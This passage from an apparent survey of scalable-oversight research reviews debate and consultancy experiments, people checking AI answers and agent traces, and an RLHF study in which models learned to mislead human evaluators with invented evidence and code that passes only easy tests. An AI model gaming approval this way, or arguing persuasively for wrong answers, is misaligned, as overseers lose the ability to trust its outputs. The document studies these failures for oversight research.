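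Overconfidence made judges' logarithmic scores much worse. The table's scores leave out the penalty for rounds. The last column shows what judges would have scored if they had reached the same verdicts but always stated their average accuracy as their confidence.

| Session | Accuracy | ECE | Judges' score | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 84% | 0.11 | −0.76 | −0.63 |
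| Consultancy with a person | 74% | 0.17 | −1.04 | −0.83 |
| Debate between AI systems | 78% | 0.16 | −1.01 | −0.76 |
| Consultancy with an AI system | 80% | 0.17 | −0.95 | −0.72 |

In every setting, judges would have scored higher by always stating their average accuracy as their confidence than they did by varying it from case to case, though they couldn't have known that average in advance. In consultancies with a person, they were right 74% of the time but scored slightly below someone who always says "50%". A few confident errors can cause this, since a single wrong verdict at 99% confidence loses 6.6 points.

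The judges that Khan and colleagues hired were instead underconfident in debates, though they were right more often when they were more confident. In debates where the judge only read the transcript, judges stated at least 75% confidence in 65% of their verdicts, and those verdicts were right 94% of the time. Overall accuracy was about 88%, so the judges must have been right on about 77% of the remaining cases, where they had stated less than 75% confidence. With Dana's 3-point penalty for wrong verdicts, an overseer would decline all of those remaining cases, although judging them would have earned slightly more than zero points.

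The cap at 95% may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. A judge who felt 99% sure had to say 95%, which rules out the worst overconfidence and can make a good judge look underconfident. Khan and colleagues also dropped nine of their 30 judges before the test. So it's hard to say whether ordinary people are underconfident after an AI debate.

Rahman and colleagues also found that judges were overconfident, especially when they stated probabilities above 80%. The judges' Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so judges did worse than that at the start and better only after debate.

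If p is the share of verdicts that are right, the earlier formula for splitting the Brier score can separate the effect of accuracy from that of the confidence ratings. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, which lowers p(1 − p) from 0.233 to 0.210. That accounts for 0.023 of the 0.041 improvement in the Brier score, and better confidence ratings account for the other 0.018. In consultancy, accuracy fell only from 61.4% to 60.0%, so worse confidence ratings account for 0.066 of the 0.069 deterioration. This is a larger effect than the 0.018 improvement from better confidence ratings in debate.

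One reason for caution about these numbers is the confidence scale, which started at 0 even though judges had already picked the answer they thought more likely. If a judge says "20%" to mean "I'm guessing", the Brier score treats this as a strong belief in the opposite answer. Some judges probably did use low numbers this way, because the published rates at which judges changed their minds imply that those who began with less than 40% confidence were right about half the time. The problem affects both debate and consultancy, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the scores themselves.

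The order of the sessions is a bigger problem. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were more practised and more careful. Their accuracy before the arguments was only about two points higher, so they weren't noticeably better informed, but careful people may get more out of any argument, and some of debate's advantage could come from this selection.

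### Advisers who argue for the wrong answer

Accuracy and Brier scores varied less between judges in debates than in consultancies. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the consultancies in which the consultant defended the wrong answer, where some judges did well and others badly. When the consultant defended the right answer, judges varied about as much as they did in debates. If debate does make judges more alike, a single confidence cutoff for abstaining would suit more of them.

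Part of that spread is luck, however. Each judge gave about 45 verdicts, roughly 23 of them on debates and 11 on misleading consultancies. If every judge had an 88% chance of being right in a debate and a 65% chance in a misleading consultancy, their individual accuracies would still vary, with standard deviations of about 7 and 14 points respectively.

Misleading consultants also explain most of the difference between the two groups in the COVID-19 experiment. Debate helped both groups about equally, taking mainstream judges from 64.2% to 71.1% and sceptics from 62.0% to 69.0%. In consultancies, sceptics improved from 59.3% to 64.3%, while mainstream judges fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. When judges had started with the right verdict and the consultant argued against it, mainstream judges gave it up in 60% of cases and sceptics in 39%.

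This pattern may be a fluke, because the test of whether belief changes the effect of debate gave p = 0.13. If it is real, one possible explanation is that people who trust official science also trust a machine that cites sources. The confidence ratings do show the same pattern, though. Rahman and colleagues counted a change in confidence as positive if it moved towards the truth. The average change was about +15 points in both groups after debate, but after consultancy it was +7 for sceptics and −13 for mainstream judges.

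These comparisons need an adviser who can make a wrong answer sound right, and AI systems haven't always been able to. In the 2023 experiment, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can recognize a clumsy lie but never quite stop suspecting an honest consultant of lying.

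An attempt to test a larger gap in knowledge failed for the same reason. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which five people who couldn't program had to say which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. They could see the code and search the web, but mostly had to rely on what the AI systems told them. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies.

In the first pilot, with GPT-4 Turbo, judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and all 10 consultancies. One question involved a program that counted sentences beginning with the word "I", and the consultant had to argue that "Hello world" contains one. When pressed for a reason, it gave an abstract and metaphorical reading of the code. Other questions were so easy that judges could work through the computation themselves.

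The second pilot used harder questions and Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024. Claude refused to help if the instructions suggested misleading anyone, so the researchers removed those suggestions. On easy questions it sometimes switched sides and argued for the correct answer. On harder ones the honest debaters also made mistakes. Judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and 9 of 10 consultancies. In the consultancies, they gave the correct answer an average probability of 87.5% when the consultant argued against it and 66% when the consultant argued for it. Those averages imply that only two of the ten consultants argued for the wrong answer.

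The post rightly treats the judges' high accuracy in consultancy as a sign that the test was invalid, rather than as evidence that consultancy works better than debate. The experiment was supposed to imitate an AI system that can exploit people's ignorance, and the consultants couldn't do that. The judges' confidence is equally uninformative, because it shows how people react to bad lies. Before any such experiment, it is useful to check whether a lone consultant can fool the judges reasonably often.

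### Better discrimination or more caution?

If judges are better calibrated after a debate, they may have become better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, or hearing two sides may have made them more cautious about every answer. General caution wouldn't help an overseer choose which cases to decline.

The evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that debate makes judges more cautious in general. Khan and colleagues' judges were slightly more confident in debates than in consultancies, but they were also 10 points more accurate, so they had more reason to be confident. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate even raised the confidence of mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after it by 10 points, while consultancy raised it by 20. Debate seems to inflate confidence less than consultancy does, but not to reduce it.

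The evidence that debate improves judges' discrimination is also incomplete, and neither the ECE nor the Brier score can settle the question. Khan and colleagues found that debate gave higher selective accuracy than consultancy at every confidence cutoff, but better verdicts alone could produce that result. Suppose one group of judges is right 88% of the time and has uninformative confidence, while another is right 78% of the time overall and 87% of the time on its surest cases. The first group has higher selective accuracy at every level of coverage, although only the second group's confidence indicates which verdicts are more likely to be right.

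Judges in debates had some discrimination. With the single cutoff at 75% confidence, the figures of 94% and 77% correspond to an AUROC of about 0.68, close to the 0.70 of the imaginary overseer Ben. Adding up several judges' confidence in each answer also worked better than counting their votes, and raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Showing that this discrimination is due to debate would require calculating the AUROC for consultancies in the same way and finding that it is lower.

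The results suggest that debate mainly improves the verdicts and avoids most of the false confidence that a single persuasive adviser creates. It remains unclear whether debate also makes people better at knowing when they are wrong, which matters more to an organization that wants its overseers to abstain.

### Scoring judges claim by claim

One proposal borrows from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise. The judge would rate every claim in a debate as true or false, with a confidence, before picking the winner. Each debate would then yield many verdicts instead of one.

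The first measure is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of true claims that the judge accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false claims that she accepts. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve: 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 98% about 2. A judge who accepts 84% of true claims and 16% of false ones has a d′ of about 1 − (−1), or 2. A judge who accepts 98% of true claims and 50% of false ones also has a d′ of about 2 − 0, or 2. The two are equally good at telling true from false, but the second is far more willing to say "true" and accepts about three times as many false claims. Accuracy alone would not show that they differ only in this willingness.

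The second measure, meta-d′, is based on how well a judge's confidence separates her correct ratings from her wrong ones. It is the d′ that an ideal judge, whose confidence used all the information behind her ratings, would need to produce the same separation. If d′ and meta-d′ are both 2, the judge's confidence reflects all of that information. If d′ is 2 but meta-d′ is only 1, she loses much of it when she decides how sure to be.

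The ratio meta-d′/d′ would suit comparisons of debate with consultancy. More accurate people usually get a higher AUROC, because their verdicts include more easy cases and fewer close calls. Dividing by d′ largely removes that advantage. A higher ratio in debates would be decent evidence that debate helps judges know when they are wrong.

No data support the proposal yet, and it has some problems. It treats a high ratio as a sign of good calibration, but the ratio measures discrimination, so Cleo would score very well despite being badly calibrated. Researchers would also have to know whether each claim is true, which takes far more work than marking one answer per debate. And claims from the same debate tend to be true or false together, so 20 of them provide less information about a judge than 20 separate questions would.

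The most serious difficulty is that an adviser can mislead without saying anything false. In the story experiments, consultants arguing for wrong answers mostly did this by quoting real passages and leaving out the ones that hurt their case. A judge could rate all their claims correctly, earn an excellent d′, and still choose the wrong answer. Experiments would therefore need to record the judge's final answer and confidence in it, as well as the claim-by-claim scores.

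### AI systems as stand-in judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many debate experiments use a weaker AI system as the judge, with mixed results. Elasky and Nakasako found no meaningful advantage for debate over consultancy when GPT-5-mini argued before GPT-5-nano, or when a larger Qwen3 model argued before a smaller one. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports an advantage in three of five pairings, including Claude Opus 4.6 arguing before Opus 4.5. The gain was 14 to 16 points on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. The same research found that a single opening speech from a critic worked as well as a debate with rebuttals.

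Such tests can cheaply narrow down which forms of debate are worth trying on people, but they are a poor guide to how people will respond. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same COVID-19 debates as their human judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the humans 70.1%, but it reached the same verdict as the human only 68% of the time. Two judges with that accuracy would agree 58% of the time if their errors were independent. Giving GPT-4o the background and beliefs of the person it replaced didn't raise agreement in debates.

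Confidence transfers even less well from model judges to human ones. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the transcripts that their human judges had read. It was overconfident in both debates and consultancies, whereas the people judging debates were underconfident. In some cases it reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, yet was more than 98% confident both times. If an employer had used GPT-4 Turbo's confidence to choose a cutoff for the people judging debates, the cutoff would have corrected for overconfidence they didn't have, and they would have declined to judge many cases that they were getting right.

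## Experiments in which people check one AI answer with limited time and sources

In most of the debate experiments, a lone adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so a judge who always accepted its answer was right only about half the time. Most people who check AI answers, by contrast, have one answer from a system that is usually right, a few minutes, and perhaps a search engine. If the system is right 75% of the time, accepting every answer gives 75% accuracy with no effort, and an overseer helps only if her accuracy is higher than that.

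### A chat assistant that made people more accurate and more confident

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an influential early experiment of this kind. Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions, first with a chat assistant built by Anthropic and then, on different questions, alone. One group worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in subjects such as law and sociology. Another had at most five minutes per question on QuALITY, a set of questions about stories that later debate experiments also used. Reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, so this group had to rely on the assistant.

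| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, people alone | 57% | 49% |
| Accuracy, model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Accuracy, model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| Accuracy, people with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Average confidence, people alone | 54% | 38% |
| Average confidence, people with the model | 80% | 75% |

People using the model were much more accurate than either the model or people working alone, but their confidence rose even more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, they went from slightly underconfident to about 5 points overconfident, and the paper's calibration error, which averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy at five confidence levels, doubled from 6 to 12 points. On the stories, people working alone had been badly underconfident, so the added confidence reduced the error from 17 points to 7.

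Accuracy fell furthest short of stated confidence on the most confident answers. Bowman and colleagues combined four people's answers to each question by multiplying the probabilities they had stated. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. That left 16 errors, when about one would be expected at 99% confidence. Declining the other 16 questions would have raised accuracy only from 78% to 81%.

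Multiplying people's probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent. If three people each give the same option 80%, the combined probability is above 99%, but all three may have got the idea from the same assistant. According to the paper, participants sometimes accepted plausible-sounding false claims and were highly confident in the resulting wrong answers.

The experiment had only four people on each set of questions. Each group originally had five, but the researchers left out the best performer because that person had beaten the model without help. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which wouldn't happen in real oversight. People's accuracy hardly improved as they went along, but the feedback may have helped them adjust their confidence.

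### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examined the transcripts to see where the gain came from. On the exam questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the assistant 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. Those who sent none did best. A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports a wider gap in a replication with a stronger model, with 3.6 messages for those who ended up right and 5.8 for those who ended up wrong. On the story questions, the number of messages made no difference.

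The researchers suggest that part of the gain on the exam questions may have come from people answering questions themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't.

A rough calculation shows that this could explain nearly all of it. People alone got 57% right. If they knew some answers and guessed among the four options on the rest, they must have known about 43%. Suppose they keep those and accept the model's answer on the remaining 57%, where it is also right 57% of the time. Their accuracy is then

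0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.755,

and the measured figure was 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because the model probably does worse on questions that people don't know. On the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, but people reached 77%, so they must have got something more from the assistant. Several of them said that they had asked it for quotations and then looked these up.

The message counts are weak evidence because people ask more about hard questions. Even someone who questioned the model very well would send more messages on the questions she got wrong. The reanalysis shows that deferring to the model could have produced the gain, so the gain doesn't prove that people can check a model's answers.

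The strategy involves no checking. Out of 100 questions, the person in the calculation accepts the model's answer on 57, and about 24 of those answers are wrong. She still does better than the model alone because she knows which 43 questions to answer herself. If she feels sure of 43 answers but is right on only half of them, she gets about 21 of those and 33 of the rest. Her total of 54 is lower than the 57 the model would have got alone.

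So she should overrule the model only on questions where she is more likely to be right than it is. Those questions become rarer as models improve. Suppose a newer model correctly answers all 43 questions she knows the answers to, and 80% of the others. It scores about 89 alone, and so does she with its help. The 11 errors are all on questions where she has nothing to compare the model's answer with, and she accepts them all.

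### Seven minutes with a model and no other source

Recchia and colleagues picked questions that few people could answer, to take away the advantage of prior knowledge. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-option questions. Participants first stated a probability on their own, then talked to GPT-3.5, a 2023 version of OpenAI's chat model, and stated a final probability. They took about seven minutes per question and couldn't look anything up. They knew that the assistant was right most of the time but not always.

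GPT-3.5 had correctly answered three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still significantly below the 75% they would have reached by accepting the model's direct answers.

According to the published figures, the model's direct answer was wrong in 192 of the 768 cases, and people got 72 of these right. Since they were right in 71% of all cases, they must have got only about 473 of the other 576 right. They therefore lost those 4 points by giving up about 103 correct answers while correcting 72 errors.

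Even the 72 corrections overstate how well people checked. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had supported the correct option during the conversation, so the person only had to agree. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

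People couldn't judge what they knew well enough for the strategy from the exam questions to work. Before talking to the model, those who said they were doing more than guessing were right 60% of the time, compared with 55% overall. Their confidence was somewhat informative, but the model was right 75% of the time, so overruling it because of that confidence would usually make things worse.

The conversations helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent. On average, someone who began 50% confident in the model's answer would have ended about 82% confident if it was right and about 69% confident if it was wrong. People therefore became more confident even in wrong answers, while an ideal checker's confidence in those would have fallen below 50%.

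### Why deferring can look like good calibration

Half of the 192 people also read two short arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each option, before they talked to it. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But on the questions the model had got wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate, with no sign of a matching loss on the questions it had got right. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The result fits with the debate experiments, where hearing the other side protected people from a misleading adviser.

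Yet the people who read both arguments had the worse Brier score, 0.376 against 0.329. These scores almost certainly use Brier's original version, in which a constant 50% scores 0.5, because in the single-probability version people who were right 73% of the time would score only 0.27 even if they claimed complete certainty about every answer.

Recchia and colleagues explain that the people who hadn't read both arguments trusted the model more, and the model was mostly right. Ana, the imaginary overseer who says 75% about every answer, beat the far more discerning Cleo in the same way. This advantage depends on the model staying as accurate as Ana thinks it is. The table compares her with a timid overseer who always leans the correct way, for a model that is right 75% of the time and for a worse one.

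| Overseer | Brier score if the model is right 75% of the time | Brier score if it is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 75% | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Says 55% if right, 45% if wrong | 0.405 | 0.405 |

When the model gets worse and Ana doesn't notice, she scores worse than someone who answers 50% to everything, while the timid overseer's score stays the same.

An experiment that reports only calibration could therefore favour whichever method makes people trust the model most. Reporting accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers avoids this, and the researchers noticed the benefit of showing both arguments this way.

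### Twenty minutes and the whole web

Seven minutes without outside sources may be too little time to check an answer well, so Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to the web. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban over several weeks. For each question, a freelancer stated a probability, read an answer by GPT-4 (a version from June 2023) with its reasoning, and stated a probability again. The freelancer then researched the question on the web for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and stated a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, but the freelancers knew only that it was right most of the time.

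The freelancers' final accuracy was 73% to 74%, no higher than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers. Each of them spent about 16 hours in total on the research.

On average, people trusted GPT-4's answer more after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. One participant wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and took this as a reason to be more confident in an incorrect answer.

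Failing to find a contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, and it is stronger evidence when the search was more likely to expose a wrong answer. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right and research exposes only 5 of the 25 wrong ones. Of the 95 answers not exposed, 75 are right, so confidence in them should rise from 75% to 79%. If research exposed 20 of the 25, it should rise to 94%. A layperson who has spent 20 minutes reading about the hearsay rule can't easily tell how likely her search was to expose a wrong answer.

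A careful researcher would also become more confident in the wrong answers whose errors she missed, so those cases alone don't show a mistake. But her average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall, because she catches the errors in some of them. In the example with 5 exposed errors, it falls from 75% to about 63%. The freelancers' average rose, so they gave too much weight to what they found, or to finding nothing.

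Still, after their research, their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than before. The odds they gave to GPT-4's answer had grown by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong. But they had also become more confident in the wrong answers. An employer would need to measure both discrimination and average confidence in wrong answers to see the improvement and the false confidence.

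Half of the freelancers also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up, but these didn't help. Legal, medical and Lojban experts later judged that, for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong, only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer, rising to 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. A model that can't locate its own errors may also be poor at suggesting what to check.

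The last 39 freelancers could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer and could research for longer than 20 minutes. Few took more time, and the group's confidence in wrong answers still rose.

### Ten people without an AI answer

Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the same 48 questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They got 73% right, about the same as the people who had seen the answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, and two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all the freelancers.

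These scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 points among people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Scores would be closer together if many people followed GPT-4, because people who accept the same answers get the same questions right. Seeing the answer first may have helped weaker researchers and held back stronger ones.

That interpretation is based on very few people. With ten scores this far apart, the true average could plausibly be from about 64% to 82%. The researchers also added this group separately and didn't assign people to it at random, so the two top scorers may simply have been unusually good.

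Both experiments are also limited because they used two-option questions, non-experts and models from 2023, and at least one freelancer passed the work on to somebody else. Newer models would get more of these questions right, which would make deferring to them more accurate on average and give people even less practice at finding errors. The results also concern only simple forms of help, but Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading model that argues for whichever answer it chooses. Debate has mostly outperformed advisers that were assigned an answer to argue for, which are much easier to beat.

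### Checking an agent's record of its work

When an AI agent operates a computer, the overseer has another source to check, a record of what the agent did, called a trace. It can include the agent's plan, a description of each action and screenshots of the pages it visited. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check traces from Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company.

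In one study, participants ran an AI agent themselves on tasks such as working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task gave a wrong result. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the correct total.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarizing a finished trace. A flowchart showed the main steps, a "citation" display linked a written explanation to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. The original trace remained available. Participants could say that the agent's answer was correct or incorrect, or that they had too little information.

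| Display | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when it was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

People were most accurate with the specification, but they also took over two minutes longer, so the extra time could explain the higher accuracy. The tasks could also explain it, because each display was tested on a different set of three. On wrong answers, the best and worst displays differ by six verdicts out of 23. The figures also count "too little information" as correct on some tasks, so they don't measure only whether people found the error.

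Participants' written explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because a sensible plan looks the same whether or not the agent carried it out properly.

For the final study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace, with check marks for each requirement and links to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants used both this display and the original one, with four tasks each, two of which the agent had got wrong. They had a soft limit of five minutes per task, could browse the web, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

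| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average confidence | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when they caught a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The slightly higher accuracy with the new display came entirely from two right answers that participants rejected with the original display and accepted with the new one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display and accepted the other 11.

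The confidence ratings are more worrying because the new display, although it saved 12 seconds per task, removed the best available sign that an acceptance was mistaken. With the original display, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer (3.64) than a right one (5.05), so an employer could have caught some of the errors by sending low-confidence acceptances to someone else. With the new display, this difference vanished, and confidence was marginally higher for wrong answers.

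The increase in confidence on accepted errors could be due to chance, because there were only 11 such errors per display. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost nothing to a very large effect. But the check marks could plausibly explain the increase. They were based on the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly claimed that the agent had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark.

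*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a larger experiment with programming agents, found a similar problem. Its 36 participants worked with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a silent defect. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

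Better displays can make a trace easier to search. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes a test in which eight people looked up facts about an agent's run, such as which files it had produced. A new interface raised their accuracy from 80% to 93% and made them faster. But the questions told them what to look for, while an overseer has to work out which fact would show that the answer is wrong.

### What extra time and sources did

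None of these experiments randomly gave some people more time than others, so the effect of time on accuracy is uncertain. People with seven minutes and no outside source reached 71% accuracy, and people with 20 minutes and the web reached 73% to 74%. The model was right 75% of the time in both cases. The small difference could easily be due to the freelancers' better pay, the different questions or the different model. In the final trace study, people spent about as long on the errors they missed (252 and 234 seconds with the two displays) as on those they caught (271 and 230 seconds).

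Time and sources can greatly raise accuracy in other conditions. People who had five minutes with a QuALITY story and no assistant got 49% right, while published results for people without a time limit are around 94%. The story contains the answer, and an ordinary reader who gets to it will recognize it. Even in law, surgery and Lojban, where unaided people did only slightly better than chance, the ten people without an AI answer got 73% right by searching the web.

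Doing research seems to help people who start without an answer, but to add little for those who start with one that is usually right. In both cases it made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Extra research time is therefore a poor reason to trust an overseer's confidence unless she has also become better at catching errors.

It might be better to have people do their research before they see the AI's answer. Bowman and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that teams of people and AI systems did worse when the system gave its answer and reasons before the person had tried the problem.

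Checking could improve abstention more than accuracy. Suppose a person who researches alone is right 73% of the time, the model is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. On two-option questions they agree 61.5% of the time, and when they agree they are right 89% of the time. When they disagree, each is right about half the time, so she should decline to judge. Comparing answers would therefore help her know when to abstain, though it would not make her more accurate than the model if she had to answer every question.

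In practice, the gain would be smaller, because questions that mislead a person often mislead a model too. A first estimate of this overlap could come from existing data, by counting how often GPT-4 and each of the ten people without an AI answer were both wrong on the same question, across the 48 questions.

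## Experiments on wrong answers that people find convincing

Abstention helps only if people doubt wrong answers more than right ones, but a wrong answer can dispel doubt by being fluently written or citing an invented statistic. When freelancers researched GPT-4's answers on the web, they became more confident even in the wrong ones. Other experiments have examined what makes wrong answers convincing and whether training can make them more convincing.

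### Training a model on human approval

Developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. A wrong answer that looks correct can therefore earn a reward too.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how RLHF affects the people who check a model's answers. One small model chose between two answers to a question about a long text from QuALITY and argued for its choice. Another small model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a collection of coding challenges with an average of 34 tests per problem. For each task, people judged answers that the model gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which version had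 produced them.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. In one, the predicted ratings imitated the judgments of people who had evaluated arguments about QuALITY texts for Khan and colleagues' debate research. In the other, they imitated the judgments of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where the public picks the better of two chatbots' replies.

There weren't enough human ratings of programs to do the same for code, so the researchers ran a pilot to see how people check programs. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as well as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and better than true correctness correlated with people's verdicts (0.49).

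The 35 evaluators of the question-answering model were experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience evaluated programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own inputs. The researchers had removed people who blindly agreed with the model or checked carelessly during a trial phase.

| Training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
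|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' correctness barely changed. A developer who tracked only approval would have greatly overestimated how much the models had improved. With one version of the question-answering model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

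The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the two versions were compared on the same questions. The result for programs is the least certain of the three, because it depends on ten people and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

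One fair objection is that a reward for passing two easy tests encourages programs that pass only easy tests. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because it resembled what their evaluators did, but a developer with a full set of tests would have no reason to use it. The researchers also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, and false acceptances rose much less than with the approval-based rewards. This suggests that the harm came from rewarding apparent correctness rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

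The evaluators also had only three minutes for a text of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and the models had only seven billion parameters. More time might have helped the evaluators, and a more capable model might have misled them further, but the experiment did not test either possibility.

Later evidence from other models is consistent with this. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had three AI raters judge two open models' answers to school mathematics problems and other questions at successive stages of training. The raters accepted some wrong answers when they saw only the answer. When they also saw the explanation, they rejected 71.7% of these for one model, Tulu 3.1, before it was trained on preferences between pairs of answers, and 60.2% afterwards. However, the raters weren't human. The two figures also cover different mistakes, because the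 model's accuracy changed between the stages, and the mistakes that remained may simply have been harder to spot.

### Why the evaluators felt sure

Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training, many passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. One evaluator was 100% confident that a program was correct after it passed all four of their tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in the full collection.

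That evaluator's reasoning would have been sensible with the original model. Suppose half of all programs are correct, correct programs always pass the evaluator's tests, and 10% of wrong programs also pass. A program that passes has a 91% chance of being correct. If training raises the share of wrong programs that pass from 10% to 50%, that chance falls to 67%. The evaluator runs the same tests and sees the same result, so she can't see that passing has become weaker evidence and still feels 91% sure.

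Training also made wrong programs harder to read. They had fewer functions and more tangled logic, which led evaluators to rely on tests instead of following the code. On the reading questions, the model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model was more consistent, which removed a sign people had used to catch errors.

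Evaluators stated their confidence in each answer as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. After the model's training, they accepted more wrong answers to the reading questions with 100% confidence. For programs, the increase in accepted wrong answers was mainly at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suspect that evaluators knew the programming problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

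An employer using a confidence cutoff could have set aside most of the additional errors in the programs by accepting only those rated at 100%, though this would also have reduced coverage. The same cutoff would have let through the additional errors on the reading questions, because people had given those wrong answers the highest rating available.

The ratings are a rough guide to what people believed, though, because of how the researchers paid them. An evaluator of programs earned $9 for a right verdict at 100% confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% she earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" always earned $2. If her verdict has probability p of being right, her average pay is

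9p + (1 − p) = 1 + 8p dollars at 100% confidence, and

4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p dollars at 75%.

Even someone who is guessing (p = 0.5) earns $5 on average by claiming certainty, compared with $3 at 75% and $2 for "unsure". Someone who cared only about money would therefore always have claimed 100%. The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure", and they warn readers not to treat the ratings as true probabilities. The comparison before and after training is still useful because the pay rules were the same for both versions of the model.

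### Explanations and the errors inside them

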